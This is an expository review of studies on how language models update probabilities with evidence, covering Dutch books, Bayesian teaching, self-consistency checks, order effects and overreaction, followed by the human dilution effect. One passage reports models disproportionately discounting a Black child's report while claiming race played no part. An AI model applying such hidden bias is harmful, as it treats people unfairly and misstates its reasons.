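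In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. Someone who paid 35 cents and 88 cents for bets on these two outcomes, each returning $1 if it won, would spend $1.23 and get back exactly $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Across separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios contained a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

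The test counted any mismatch, however small, and the models' answers varied randomly from call to call, so two probabilities sampled in separate calls would rarely add up to exactly 100%. Within one conversation the test is easy, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 35% only has to answer 65%. The two answers then agree, but both could be far from what the evidence supports.

Eliciting the prior and the posterior in separate calls therefore introduces the inconsistency that Filbry and colleagues found, so part of the difference between the two answers may be unrelated to the evidence.

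### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) tested whether models that update badly without reasoning could learn to do better from examples. The task is a simulated travel assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the assistant has to infer from the user's choices how much each matters. There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly.

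That program picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the models barely improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, just above the 33% expected from random guessing. Human participants went from 39% to 47%. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not help much, and neither did extending the task to 30 rounds.

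Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models further on recorded conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user wanted. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it recommended the flight that the Bayesian program would have guessed, which was often wrong in early rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations. Training used only flights, and the last two columns show final-round accuracy on other tasks.

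| Model | Training | Flights, after round 1 | Flights, after round 5 | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | correct answers | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | correct answers | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
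| | correct answers | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

Models learn better from Bayesian guesses than from correct answers because the guess is always the best conclusion from the evidence so far, and the model needs to learn to draw such conclusions. In the first rounds, nothing in the conversation points to the correct answer, so a model trained on it has to imitate choices that the evidence doesn't support.

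The transfer to hotels is less surprising, since that task has the same structure with different features. Web shopping is a better test because it uses real product descriptions and the range of possible preferences is too wide for an exact Bayesian program. Bayesian teaching still helped there, though less than direct training on shopping would have. For Qwen, it was only three points better than training on correct answers.

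The results were different with 500 human users. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because most people want cheap flights, but did not improve with feedback. The Bayesian-taught models did improve, and even beat the Bayesian program. That program assumes that users always follow their own preferences, which real users often don't do, so it was the correct standard only for the simulated users, who fit its assumptions.

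A model could imitate Bayesian answers without keeping track of anything like a credence. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside the trained versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version taught on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, and the version taught on correct answers 69%. Shuffling the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either, unlike the models in which Kawada and Kellis found that the later message weighed more. (An equal average does not guarantee that each individual answer stayed the same.)

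The two models also made different mistakes. When the Bayesian-taught model was wrong, it put 52% of its probability on the program's second choice and 17% on the last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Tsvilodub and colleagues could decode the correct credences about the user's preferences more accurately from the Bayesian-taught model's middle layers than from the other model's. Copying the representation of these credences into the other model improved its recommendations, but they were still not as good as the Bayesian-taught model's. The other model therefore lacked both good credences and a good way of turning them into a choice. *BayesBench* found the same division between inferring a user's type and predicting a rating.

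The models in these experiments date from 2024, have fewer than ten billion parameters and answer without reasoning. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help a model that can already work out the answer by reasoning.

### When nobody states the likelihoods

ProteinWorld gives the model every likelihood, so near-perfect scores show that it recognises a Bayesian problem and calculates correctly. Calculation is unlikely to limit current models that can reason and run code. But a doctor's letter or a colleague's objection doesn't come with a likelihood ratio, so the model has to estimate one, and that estimate can be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

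In an intermediate setup, the model has to estimate the probabilities from past cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models tables of earlier cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. They separately asked for a decision with stated costs, which let them distinguish a wrong probability from a poor choice. In the code review, suppose the team should block any change that is more than 40% likely to be unsafe, and the correct probability for one change is 43%. A model that estimates 33% will let the change through because its probability is wrong, while a model that estimates 43% and still lets it through has made a poor choice.

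With no features or only one, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when they reasoned first. Errors appeared with more features, and at five features most of the loss for Gemini and Claude came from wrong probabilities. Some of these probabilities may have been reasonable under a different reading of the task. Only the number of active features mattered in the benchmark, but the prompt did not say so, and the errors shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the models as if each combination of features had its own probability. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 also had trouble acting on probabilities, choosing the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time even when the prompt supplied the correct probability.

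Sun and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning and found that rewarding accurate probabilities did not necessarily improve decisions. Rewarding good decisions improved them, but did not make the stated probabilities more accurate. A model that has learned to act well on evidence in one format may therefore still state inaccurate probabilities.

A prompt can also leave out the prior. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026), models see examples of what a tiny hidden program does and predict its next output. The reference covers all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and treats shorter ones as more probable, but the prompt doesn't mention this. The best of 105 model configurations, which included frontier systems, answered 92% of the questions correctly. Yet of the 46 configurations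 whose probabilities Ozelim and Zenil could read, 45 were further from the reference than a predictor that treats every next symbol as equally likely. The models may have started from a different prior over programs, so the distance alone doesn't prove that they updated badly.

Another of their results bears more directly on integration. For every two tasks that a model began to solve when given more examples, it began to fail one that it had already solved. The reference failed one for every nine it gained, and always solved it again later.

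With ordinary evidence, researchers can at least check whether stronger evidence has more effect. In Zeng and Zhang's test on intensive-care patients, subtle, moderate and strong signs of deterioration raised Qwen3-8B's risk estimate by an average of 16, 31 and 45 points, and the increases were in the right order in 99.9% of cases. However, a model could pass this test even if every update were twice as large as it should be.

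Open-ended research tasks suggest that models can update too much. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models proposed batches of candidates in biochemical search problems and revised their proposals as results came in. The models overreacted to new data, judging by credences estimated from both their written reasoning and the candidates they chose. The first set of results seems to have overwritten most of their prior beliefs, which came from their own knowledge of the subject. That first update was close to replacement, while later updates were closer to the right size.

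Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, isolated the step in which a model decides how much weight to give evidence. They told ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models the exact mix of chips in two urns, as in Edwards's experiments. Another participant then reported the colour of a chip, and the model had to estimate how reliable that report was. The reports were true 80% of the time. With 70–30 urns, a chip that the model sees directly has a likelihood ratio of 2.33. A report that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.62/0.38, or 1.63. A report that is right half the time has a ratio of 1, so the model should ignore it.

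The models often chose exactly one half, which gives the report no weight even if the later arithmetic is correct. They did this in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the participant, in 17% when it described a white boy in elementary school, and in 77% when it described a Black boy of the same age. They usually justified it by saying that race and age should play no part in the assessment. When the models did assess Black participants, they trusted them slightly more than white ones, so an audit of only the assessed reports would have found no bias against Black participants.

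Models discarded reports about twice as often when warned that reports are sometimes inaccurate. Feedback worked better than the warning. When Arnold and colleagues repeated the game for twelve rounds and revealed after each one whether the report had been true, the difference in trust between Black and white participants with identical records fell below two percentage points in four of the five configurations.

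## Checks that need no known correct answer

When a model reads a doctor's letter, a bug report or a news story, nobody can calculate the credence it should reach. Researchers can still check whether its answers are consistent. They can compare an update with the one implied by the model's own prior and likelihoods, present the same evidence in a different order, or look for patterns in a long series of updates. Each check misses some errors. For example, a model that ignores all evidence passes the order check because it gives the same answer in every order.

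### The posterior that a model's own answers imply

A researcher can test a model's self-consistency by asking for its prior, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and its posterior. The researcher then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior from the prior and the two likelihoods, and compares it with the one the model stated. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, uses the same comparison.

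In the code review, suppose a model gives a prior of 20% and estimates that the test flags 50% of unsafe changes and 5% of safe ones. Its likelihood ratio is 10, so the implied posterior is 71%. The model passes the check if it answers 71% and fails if it answers 60%, even though 60% is correct given the test's real error rates. Self-consistency concerns only how a model combines its inputs. In the experiment by Arnold and colleagues, the models that rated another participant's report as no better than chance could have passed by ignoring the report.

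Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, ran the test on medical records. They split each patient's measurements at random into two parts, asked for the probability of diabetes based on the first part, then revealed the rest in a second turn and asked again. The mean squared difference between the stated and the implied posterior was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.11 to 0.25 for the other six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The square roots of these figures give typical gaps of 24 percentage points for Llama and 33 to 50 for the others.

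The extra measurements also made predictions worse for every model except GPT-4o. Their stated posteriors predicted the real diagnosis less accurately than their priors or their implied posteriors did. These models' own likelihoods therefore contained useful information that they did not use when they answered directly.

Some of the gap may come from how the credences were measured. The models often refused to state a number for a diagnosis, so Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter, T or F, and used its probability as the credence. As in the coin task of Samanta and colleagues, these probabilities may reflect best guesses instead of credences.

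*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Filbry and colleagues report that the study used four fixed hypotheses and measured the KL divergence from the posterior implied by the model's own priors and likelihoods. Some procedures produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb and often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world badly, so an exact calculation from them gives a worse answer than a rough method that doesn't use them.

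In the diabetes study, by contrast, the implied posterior was usually the better predictor. A gap between the two posteriors shows that something is wrong, but a researcher needs real outcomes to know which to trust.

The check can also be too easy to pass. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a psychology experiment with GPT-4o and a Claude model. 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model gave the evidence zero probability if the claim was false. An infinite ratio implies a posterior of 100% whatever the prior. 75% of GPT-4o's stated posteriors and 89% of Claude's were 95% or higher, so both models counted as accurate updaters. We can infer very little from that agreement about how they would weigh moderate evidence.

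### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran and colleagues measured self-consistency without asking for numbers. Their models read a text such as "I prefer reading social observers. My favourite author is", and the researchers recorded the probability of each possible ending, such as Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. Separate runs supplied the priors, from the same text without the evidence, and the likelihoods, from a text that named the author first. For each pair of authors, they calculated two quantities:

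- expected change = log of (probability of the evidence given Austen / probability of the evidence given Shakespeare)
- observed change = log-odds of Austen over Shakespeare after the evidence − log-odds before it

If a model assigns "social observers" three times the probability after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, that evidence should triple the model's odds of Austen over Shakespeare. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes. Imran and colleagues calculated it over 6,460 combinations, each with a pair of options, a piece of evidence and an opening text, from ten categories such as novelists. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family.

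| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

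Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. Some of the small models are among the oldest, so the trend across families partly reflects better training. But the coefficient also rose with size within each family, apart from one reversal among the GPT-2 models.

A correlation does not measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved half as far as its own likelihoods required would still have a correlation of 1. Between the two GPT-2 models, the correlation rose while the slope moved slightly further from the correct value of 1.

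The coefficient is also weak at detecting replacement. A model that dropped its prior completely would still score 0.71, close to the scores of the largest models in the table, if its prior log-odds varied as much as the evidence and independently of it. Fitting separate slopes for the prior and the evidence, as in Grether's regression, would show whether the model had dropped its prior.

Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because average error has a worse flaw. If a model gave every token the same probability, the expected and observed changes would both be zero, so its error would be zero. They suggest this flaw may explain why an earlier study found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

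*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the coefficient to long strategic interactions in which the model has incomplete information. It uses both the credences the model states and those read from inside it. Both became less coherent as the interaction went on, which a test of single updates would not have shown.

### The same evidence in another order

Independent pieces of evidence should lead to the same final credence in any order. Comparing the results of different orders needs no likelihoods and is good at detecting replacement. In the code review, a model that uses only the base rate and the latest message gives 11% if the reviewer's report comes last and 60% if the test result comes last. People who answer after every item also tend to fail this check, as the belief-adjustment model predicts.

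*Elicitation Matters* (2026) tests whether the order of evidence affects models that predict the values of an unknown function from a few measured points. The researchers revealed the same measurements with the most informative first, the least informative first, or in random order. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for this task, always ended in the same state, but the language model could end with different predictions. When the least informative measurements came first, the language model stayed confident and barely updated for longer.

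The direction of the order effect varies between studies. Kawada and Kellis found that the later of two messages had more influence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* placed the same experimental result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a sequence of ten, and in four models the result moved the credence more when it came first.

A model can be right to update more on a result when it comes first. The results in that study come from related experiments, such as those on similar drugs, so a later result may largely repeat earlier ones. If two reports in the code review describe the same test run, the first to arrive should multiply the odds by 6 and the second should leave them unchanged. The final estimate is 60% in either order. A fair test therefore compares final credences, since even a perfect Bayesian's individual updates may depend on the order.

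The order check misses any error that affects all the evidence equally. A model that keeps its whole prior but gives every new item half its proper weight ends at 30% in the code review whichever report comes first, so it passes, as does a model that counts every item twice.

This check can also raise false alarms. If the later message corrects the earlier one or reports that the situation has changed, the two orders should produce different answers. Models also vary when they answer an identical prompt twice, as Jhang found, so confirming a small order effect takes many repetitions.

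### Whether the next change is predictable

Before the test in the code review runs, the estimate is 20%. Of 100 changes, the test will flag 20, and the estimate for those will rise to 60%. It will clear the other 80, and the estimate for those will fall to 10%. The average of the later estimates is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

In every correct update, a credence should equal the expected value of the next credence, because anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. The size of the next change may be predictable, but the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, should average to zero. Yamin and colleagues use the same principle, which they call the law of iterated expectation, to test whether elicited credences are consistent.

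He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test the property with a regression:

change in credence = slope × prior credence + constant

For a Bayesian with accurate priors, the slope of the change in credence against the starting credence is zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They asked models about future events, opinions posted on a Reddit debate forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A judge model rated the position at the start and end of each answer's reasoning. Positive slopes were common in all three areas, and where the correct answers were known, stronger entrenchment was associated with less accurate answers.

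The slope can't show whether the prior or the reasoning is at fault. If a model starts at a cautious 55% when its knowledge supports 80%, and its reasoning then corrects the estimate, the regression would count that improvement as entrenchment.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a situation without outside evidence. A model repeatedly answers the same multiple-choice question, with its earlier answers in its context. Those answers are samples from its own probabilities and add no new information, so its credences should not change on average. The credences drifted in the early rounds, which the paper treats as a violation of the property.

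### Movement and uncertainty

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used the martingale property to test the size of updates. Their test is the one that Augenblick and colleagues applied to betting and option prices: for a Bayesian, average movement, the squared change in a credence p, equals the average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p). The proof takes one step. If the new credence equals the old one on average, both quantities simplify to

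average of (new credence)² − (old credence)²

Suppose someone starts at 50%, receives a signal that is right 70% of the time, and then learns the truth. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero, so the average movement should total 0.25. A Bayesian goes to 70% or 30% after the signal, a movement of 0.2² = 0.04. When the truth comes out, the Bayesian moves another 0.3² in 70% of cases and 0.7² in the other 30%, an average of 0.21.

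| Response to the signal | Credence after it | Movement at the signal | Average movement at the truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Too strong | 90% or 10% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Too weak | 60% or 40% | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| None | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who ignores the signal passes the test. Someone who moves half as far as they should falls short by 0.02, the largest shortfall possible in this example. The test is therefore much better at detecting overreaction than underreaction.

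Overreaction also shows up late. The person who jumps to 90% has a movement of 0.16 at the signal, and their uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.09. Movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty only when the person learns the truth and has to correct their credence, so a study has to keep tracking the credence after the suspected overreaction.

A person who replaces old evidence with new fails the test. Suppose a second signal of the same quality arrives before the truth is revealed, and the person judges by the latest signal alone. The two signals disagree 42% of the time, and each disagreement moves the credence from 70% to 30% or from 30% to 70%. The total movement averages 0.32, when it should still be 0.25.

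However, the averages depend on what actually happens, so a perfect Bayesian with a bad prior also fails the check. Someone who starts 90% sure of claims that are true only half the time, and then learns the truth, moves 0.41 on average while their uncertainty falls by 0.09. That looks like overreaction, although the only mistake was the starting point. A single case can't establish overreaction either, because a Bayesian who receives a false signal in the example moves 0.53.

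### Models that choose experiments

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* bases its finding of overreaction on the movement test and the regression. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each searched a dataset for the best candidate, such as the combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature that makes a chemical reaction work best. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed up to ten candidates and received their measured results.

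A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, read the models' reasoning and estimated the probability those models assigned to each option belonging to the best candidate. These estimates correlated at 0.76 with the credences that the researchers inferred from the proposed candidates.

Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty at every step, and the regression slope was negative, so high credences tended to fall and low ones to rise. Both results indicate overreaction. The first update was about three times as large as the average later one and seems to have replaced most of the prior.

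A large first update can be right because the first results replace guesswork with data, so the excess movement is better evidence of an error than the factor of three. The excess also appeared when the researchers removed the chemistry and gave the options unrelated names such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". The models had no chemical knowledge to discard in that version, so discarding it can't fully explain the excess.

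Noisy readings can make a rational agent look as if it overreacts. Suppose a credence stays at 60%, but each reading is five points too high or too low at random. The squared difference between consecutive readings then averages 0.005. Over ten updates, this adds 0.05 to the total of squared changes, a fifth of what a Bayesian averages in going from 50% to certainty.

The researchers estimated this noise from reversals, because a reading that is too high makes the credence appear to rise and then fall back. They tested their correction for the noise on a simulated perfect Bayesian with noisy readings, and it reduced the apparent excess from 0.024 to about zero. Real overreaction also produces reversals, so the correction probably removes some real overreaction. The models still overreacted after the correction.

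He et al. found the opposite pattern, entrenchment, without correcting for noise. Random noise can't explain their result, since it pushes the slope down and theirs was positive. The two studies more likely differ because He et al.'s models often reasoned without new data, whereas the models in the biochemical study received new measurements in every round.

These checks can't show that a model used all the evidence it received. A model that ignored half the measurements and updated perfectly on the rest would pass both.

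### Human forecasters as the yardstick

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compare models with people who received the same kind of news. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of a news item and a yes-or-no question from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each question had at least 100 individual forecasts. They measure models against the change in the site's combined forecast rather than the final outcome, because a 5% forecast is not necessarily a mistake if the event happens.

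Yuan and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of them trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered once as of the question's date, without news, and once as of the news item's date, with the news. Its forecast moved in the same direction as the crowd's, or stayed unchanged when the crowd's did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing among "up", "down" and "unchanged" would get 33%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but move too little, but the claim about direction is hard to reconcile with these figures.

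The answer format probably explains part of the low score. The models rated the probability on a scale from 1 to 10, while any change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move. If the crowd went from 60% to 62% and the model answered 6 both times, the model was marked wrong. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the two larger reasoning models' answers matched the crowd's move 47% and 49% of the time.

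Another weakness of the size comparison is that the crowd's change reflects everything that happened since the question's date, but the model saw one news item, so a correct response could be smaller than the crowd's. Yuan and colleagues also gave the models all the news items in order, which should have reduced this problem, but agreement on direction fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion one. Missing news was therefore not the main reason for the poor results.

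EvolveCast can't detect errors that the crowd shares. If forecasters update too little on strong evidence, as people do in card experiments, a model that updates correctly will seem to overreact. The results are also weak evidence about current models, which are far larger than the ones tested.

### Updates and later outcomes

If the truth is eventually known for many cases, researchers can check whether a model's updates are the right size on average without knowing the correct posterior for any single case. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* does this with biological hypotheses that real experiments had already tested. Among hypotheses with similar starting credences, those the model raises by 3 decibans, which doubles the odds, should have twice the odds of proving true as those it leaves unchanged. If the observed odds differ by less than the model's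 updates imply, the model is overreacting.

The models overreacted, even though all the evidence together had barely moved Claude Opus 5 toward the truth. Both results can hold because large updates on individual pieces of evidence can mostly cancel out. Training Qwen3 with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities brought the size of its updates closest to what the outcomes justified.

A model's updates can be the right size on average but wrong for most individual pieces of evidence, because giving too much weight to some evidence can offset giving too little to other evidence. All the models in that study gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way as the drug in question. All but the specially trained ones gave too much weight to summaries of activity across the whole genome, which bear on the hypothesis only indirectly.

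## When irrelevant or weak evidence weakens a judgment

People often make less extreme judgments when they read strong evidence together with irrelevant details than when they read the strong evidence alone. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. A language model that reads long documents and transcripts often has to find a few important lines among many unimportant ones, so the same error could affect many of its judgments.

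### The student who kept plants

The best-known demonstration comes from a 1981 paper by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes one of the 1981 tasks. People who learned only that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made strong predictions about the student's grades, while those who also learned irrelevant facts, such as how many plants the student kept, made more moderate ones.

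Tetlock and Boettger tested whether people handle irrelevant details differently when they have to justify their answers. They repeated the task with 160 undergraduates and added a similar one about how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser. Half of the undergraduates expected a recorded interview about the information they had used, while the rest knew their answers were anonymous.

The irrelevant details about the student included that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In pretests, at least 80% of raters considered each detail useless for predicting grades, and a separate group found the details equally useless in combination. If a detail such as cheerfulness suggested an average student, it would be correct to move the prediction toward the average, but in another check most raters did not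 think the details suggested this.

The table shows how far the predictions were from the average, in grade points for the student and in steps on an 11-point scale for the patient.

| Information | Student, private answer | Student, interview expected | Patient, private answer | Patient, interview expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
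| With opposing evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

In the student task, irrelevant details moved predictions 45% of the way back to the average when the answers were private and 82% when the undergraduates expected an interview. In the interview group, the details weakened predictions almost as much as opposing evidence did. General caution can't explain this, because the same group made the most extreme predictions when all the evidence agreed.

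The undergraduates also wrote down their thoughts, and those who expected an interview tried hard to find a use for every detail. One thought the short relationships suggested emotional instability and therefore poor grades, while another thought the sports suggested energy and therefore good grades. Thinking harder made their judgments worse because they assumed that everything they had read must matter.

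### Adding and averaging

Nobody knows the correct grade for a student who studies 3 hours a week, so this task can't show which prediction was more accurate, but an experiment with beads can show how accurate a judgment is. *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1975 study by James Shanteau, who used a version of Edwards's bookbag task. Box A held 70% white beads and 30% red, and box B held the reverse. In one condition, the experimenter drew white, white, white, red, white, red, and after every two beads the participants estimated the probability that the beads came from box A.

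As with Edwards's chips, only the difference between the two counts matters. That difference is two after the first pair, which gives odds of (7/3)² and a probability of 84.5%. Each later pair contains one white and one red bead, which cancel out, so adding up the evidence still gives 84.5%. But the participants' average estimate fell from 69.3% to 64.0% and then to 60.6%.

Conservatism explains why the estimates were too low but not why they fell. Someone who gave every bead about half its proper weight would answer 69% all three times, because the later beads would still cancel each other out.

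Averaging does predict a fall. Suppose a person counts each white bead as 100% and each red bead as 0%, and represents the initial uncertainty by three imaginary beads at 50%. After two white beads, the average is

(3 × 50% + 2 × 100%) / 5 = 70%

| Beads so far | Adding the evidence (correct) | Averaging | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84.5% | 70.0% | 69.3% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84.5% | 64.3% | 64.0% |
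| 4 white, 2 red | 84.5% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

The close match depends partly on using three imaginary beads, since other numbers fit less well. But averaging predicts a decline with any number of imaginary beads, while adding never does.

The averages would be reasonable if the task were to estimate an unknown share of white beads in a box. The best estimate would then start near one half and follow the proportion drawn, much like the formula for an unknown coin in *BayesBench*. The participants may have been tracking the proportion of white beads, which fell from 100% to 75% to 67%, instead of the difference between the two counts. Griffin and Tversky found the same with coin tosses.

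However, partial replacement fits these three estimates as well as averaging does. Suppose a person keeps only 73% of their earlier log-odds at each new pair (a weight below 1 on the prior in Grether's regression) and correctly treats the pair as neutral. Their estimates would go from 69.3% to 64.4% and then 60.7%. The red bead also came last in both later pairs, so extra weight on the latest bead would have lowered the estimates too.

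Presenting all the evidence at once removes both of these alternatives, because there is no earlier answer to discount and no latest message. Hotaling and colleagues did this with pictures of faces, which 19 students assigned to one of two families based on resemblance to the man at the head of each family. The researchers blended the two men's faces to different degrees, so that the top and bottom halves of a face could independently provide weak, medium or strong evidence.

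Participants were often less accurate when they saw two face halves that pointed to the same family than when they saw the stronger half alone. The loss was greatest when one half gave strong evidence and the other weak evidence. It was also greater when the researchers shifted the halves apart horizontally, which made them harder to see as one face.

Averaging can't explain all the results. Adding a second half of a face improved accuracy even when it was as weak as the first, which would leave the average unchanged. Hotaling and colleagues propose that people repeatedly sample evidence from the top half, the bottom half or the whole face until they have enough to decide. In their account, sampling a weak half leaves less time for a strong one, but when both halves are weak, seeing them as a whole still helps.

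### Why an irrelevant detail has any effect

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley argued that dilution occurs because people predict by similarity. On their account, people predict low grades for a student who studies 3 hours a week because that student resembles their image of someone with low grades. Facts about tennis or house plants are not part of that image, so adding them reduces the resemblance and makes the prediction less extreme.

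If that is right, the effect should depend on the detail. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart conclude from two experiments that the effect depends on whether a detail makes the person seem a better or worse example of the category, even if the detail has no predictive value. A detail that seems typical of lazy students could therefore make the prediction more extreme. An experiment that uses only atypical details will show dilution, and researchers may wrongly attribute it to irrelevance in general.

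Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, attribute part of the effect to people's assumption, carried over from everyday conversation, that they are told things because those things are relevant. A participant who reads that a student is cheerful may assume that the experimenter had a reason for mentioning this. They tested this explanation with product descriptions, warning half of the participants that some of the information might not be relevant. They report that the dilution effect disappeared among the warned participants.

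However, assuming that extra details are relevant justifies dilution only if the listener also expects them to qualify the main point. Without that expectation, someone who thinks cheerfulness matters but has no idea whether it goes with good or bad grades should consider it equally likely in both kinds of student. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the prediction should not change. Expecting a qualification may be fair in conversation, where people often add a fact to correct a one-sided impression.

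Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to present information so that it did not seem to come from the experimenter. Participants read about a real death in Paris and estimated how likely the defendant was to have assaulted the victim. They then read strong evidence that the defendant had repeatedly threatened the victim. Some also read irrelevant details, that he took long strides and wore bright clothes. When the information had no named source, the threats alone raised the average estimate by 9 points, and the threats with the irrelevant details raised it by 5. When witnesses supplied the information, the threats alone raised the estimate by 7 points, and the threats with the details lowered it by 1.

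Madsen and colleagues conclude that the effect does not depend on conversation with the experimenter. But in the witness version, a trustworthy social worker described the threats and a drug user with a serious personality disorder described the clothes, so participants may have reacted to the prosecution's choice of witness. In a second study, one person commented that the prosecution might lose credibility by calling someone with nothing substantial to say.

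In that second study, 100 people estimated how convinced a juror would be. When the social worker described the threats, the estimate rose from 57% to 72%, but it was only 64% when the other witness added irrelevant testimony. When the witnesses swapped roles, the irrelevant testimony made no significant difference. Madsen and colleagues infer that dilution does not occur when a reliable person provides the irrelevant information. However, after the swap, the unreliable witness described the threats, and this testimony lowered the estimate from 64% to 56%, so there was no strong incriminating evidence left to dilute.

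In *A dilution effect without dilution*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with a task that had objectively correct answers. Participants overestimated strong evidence when they saw it alone, but judged strong and irrelevant evidence together fairly accurately. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, an earlier study of simple images, found the same when participants judged likelihood ratios. The explanations above all assume instead that the error lies in how people handle the irrelevant detail.

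Sanborn and colleagues suggest that people fill in missing evidence in a biased way. Someone who knows only that a student studies 3 hours a week may imagine a student who is lazy in every way. Details about the student's plants and tennis then replace some of those imagined facts, so the prediction, which had been too extreme, becomes more moderate.

This explanation does not work for Shanteau's beads. The estimate based on strong evidence alone was 69.3%, already well below the correct 84.5%, and the later beads increased the error. The explanation could work for the grade predictions, where no correct answer is available to rule it out, so the drop in confidence after an irrelevant detail may have corrected an error in that task.

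### Weak support that backfires

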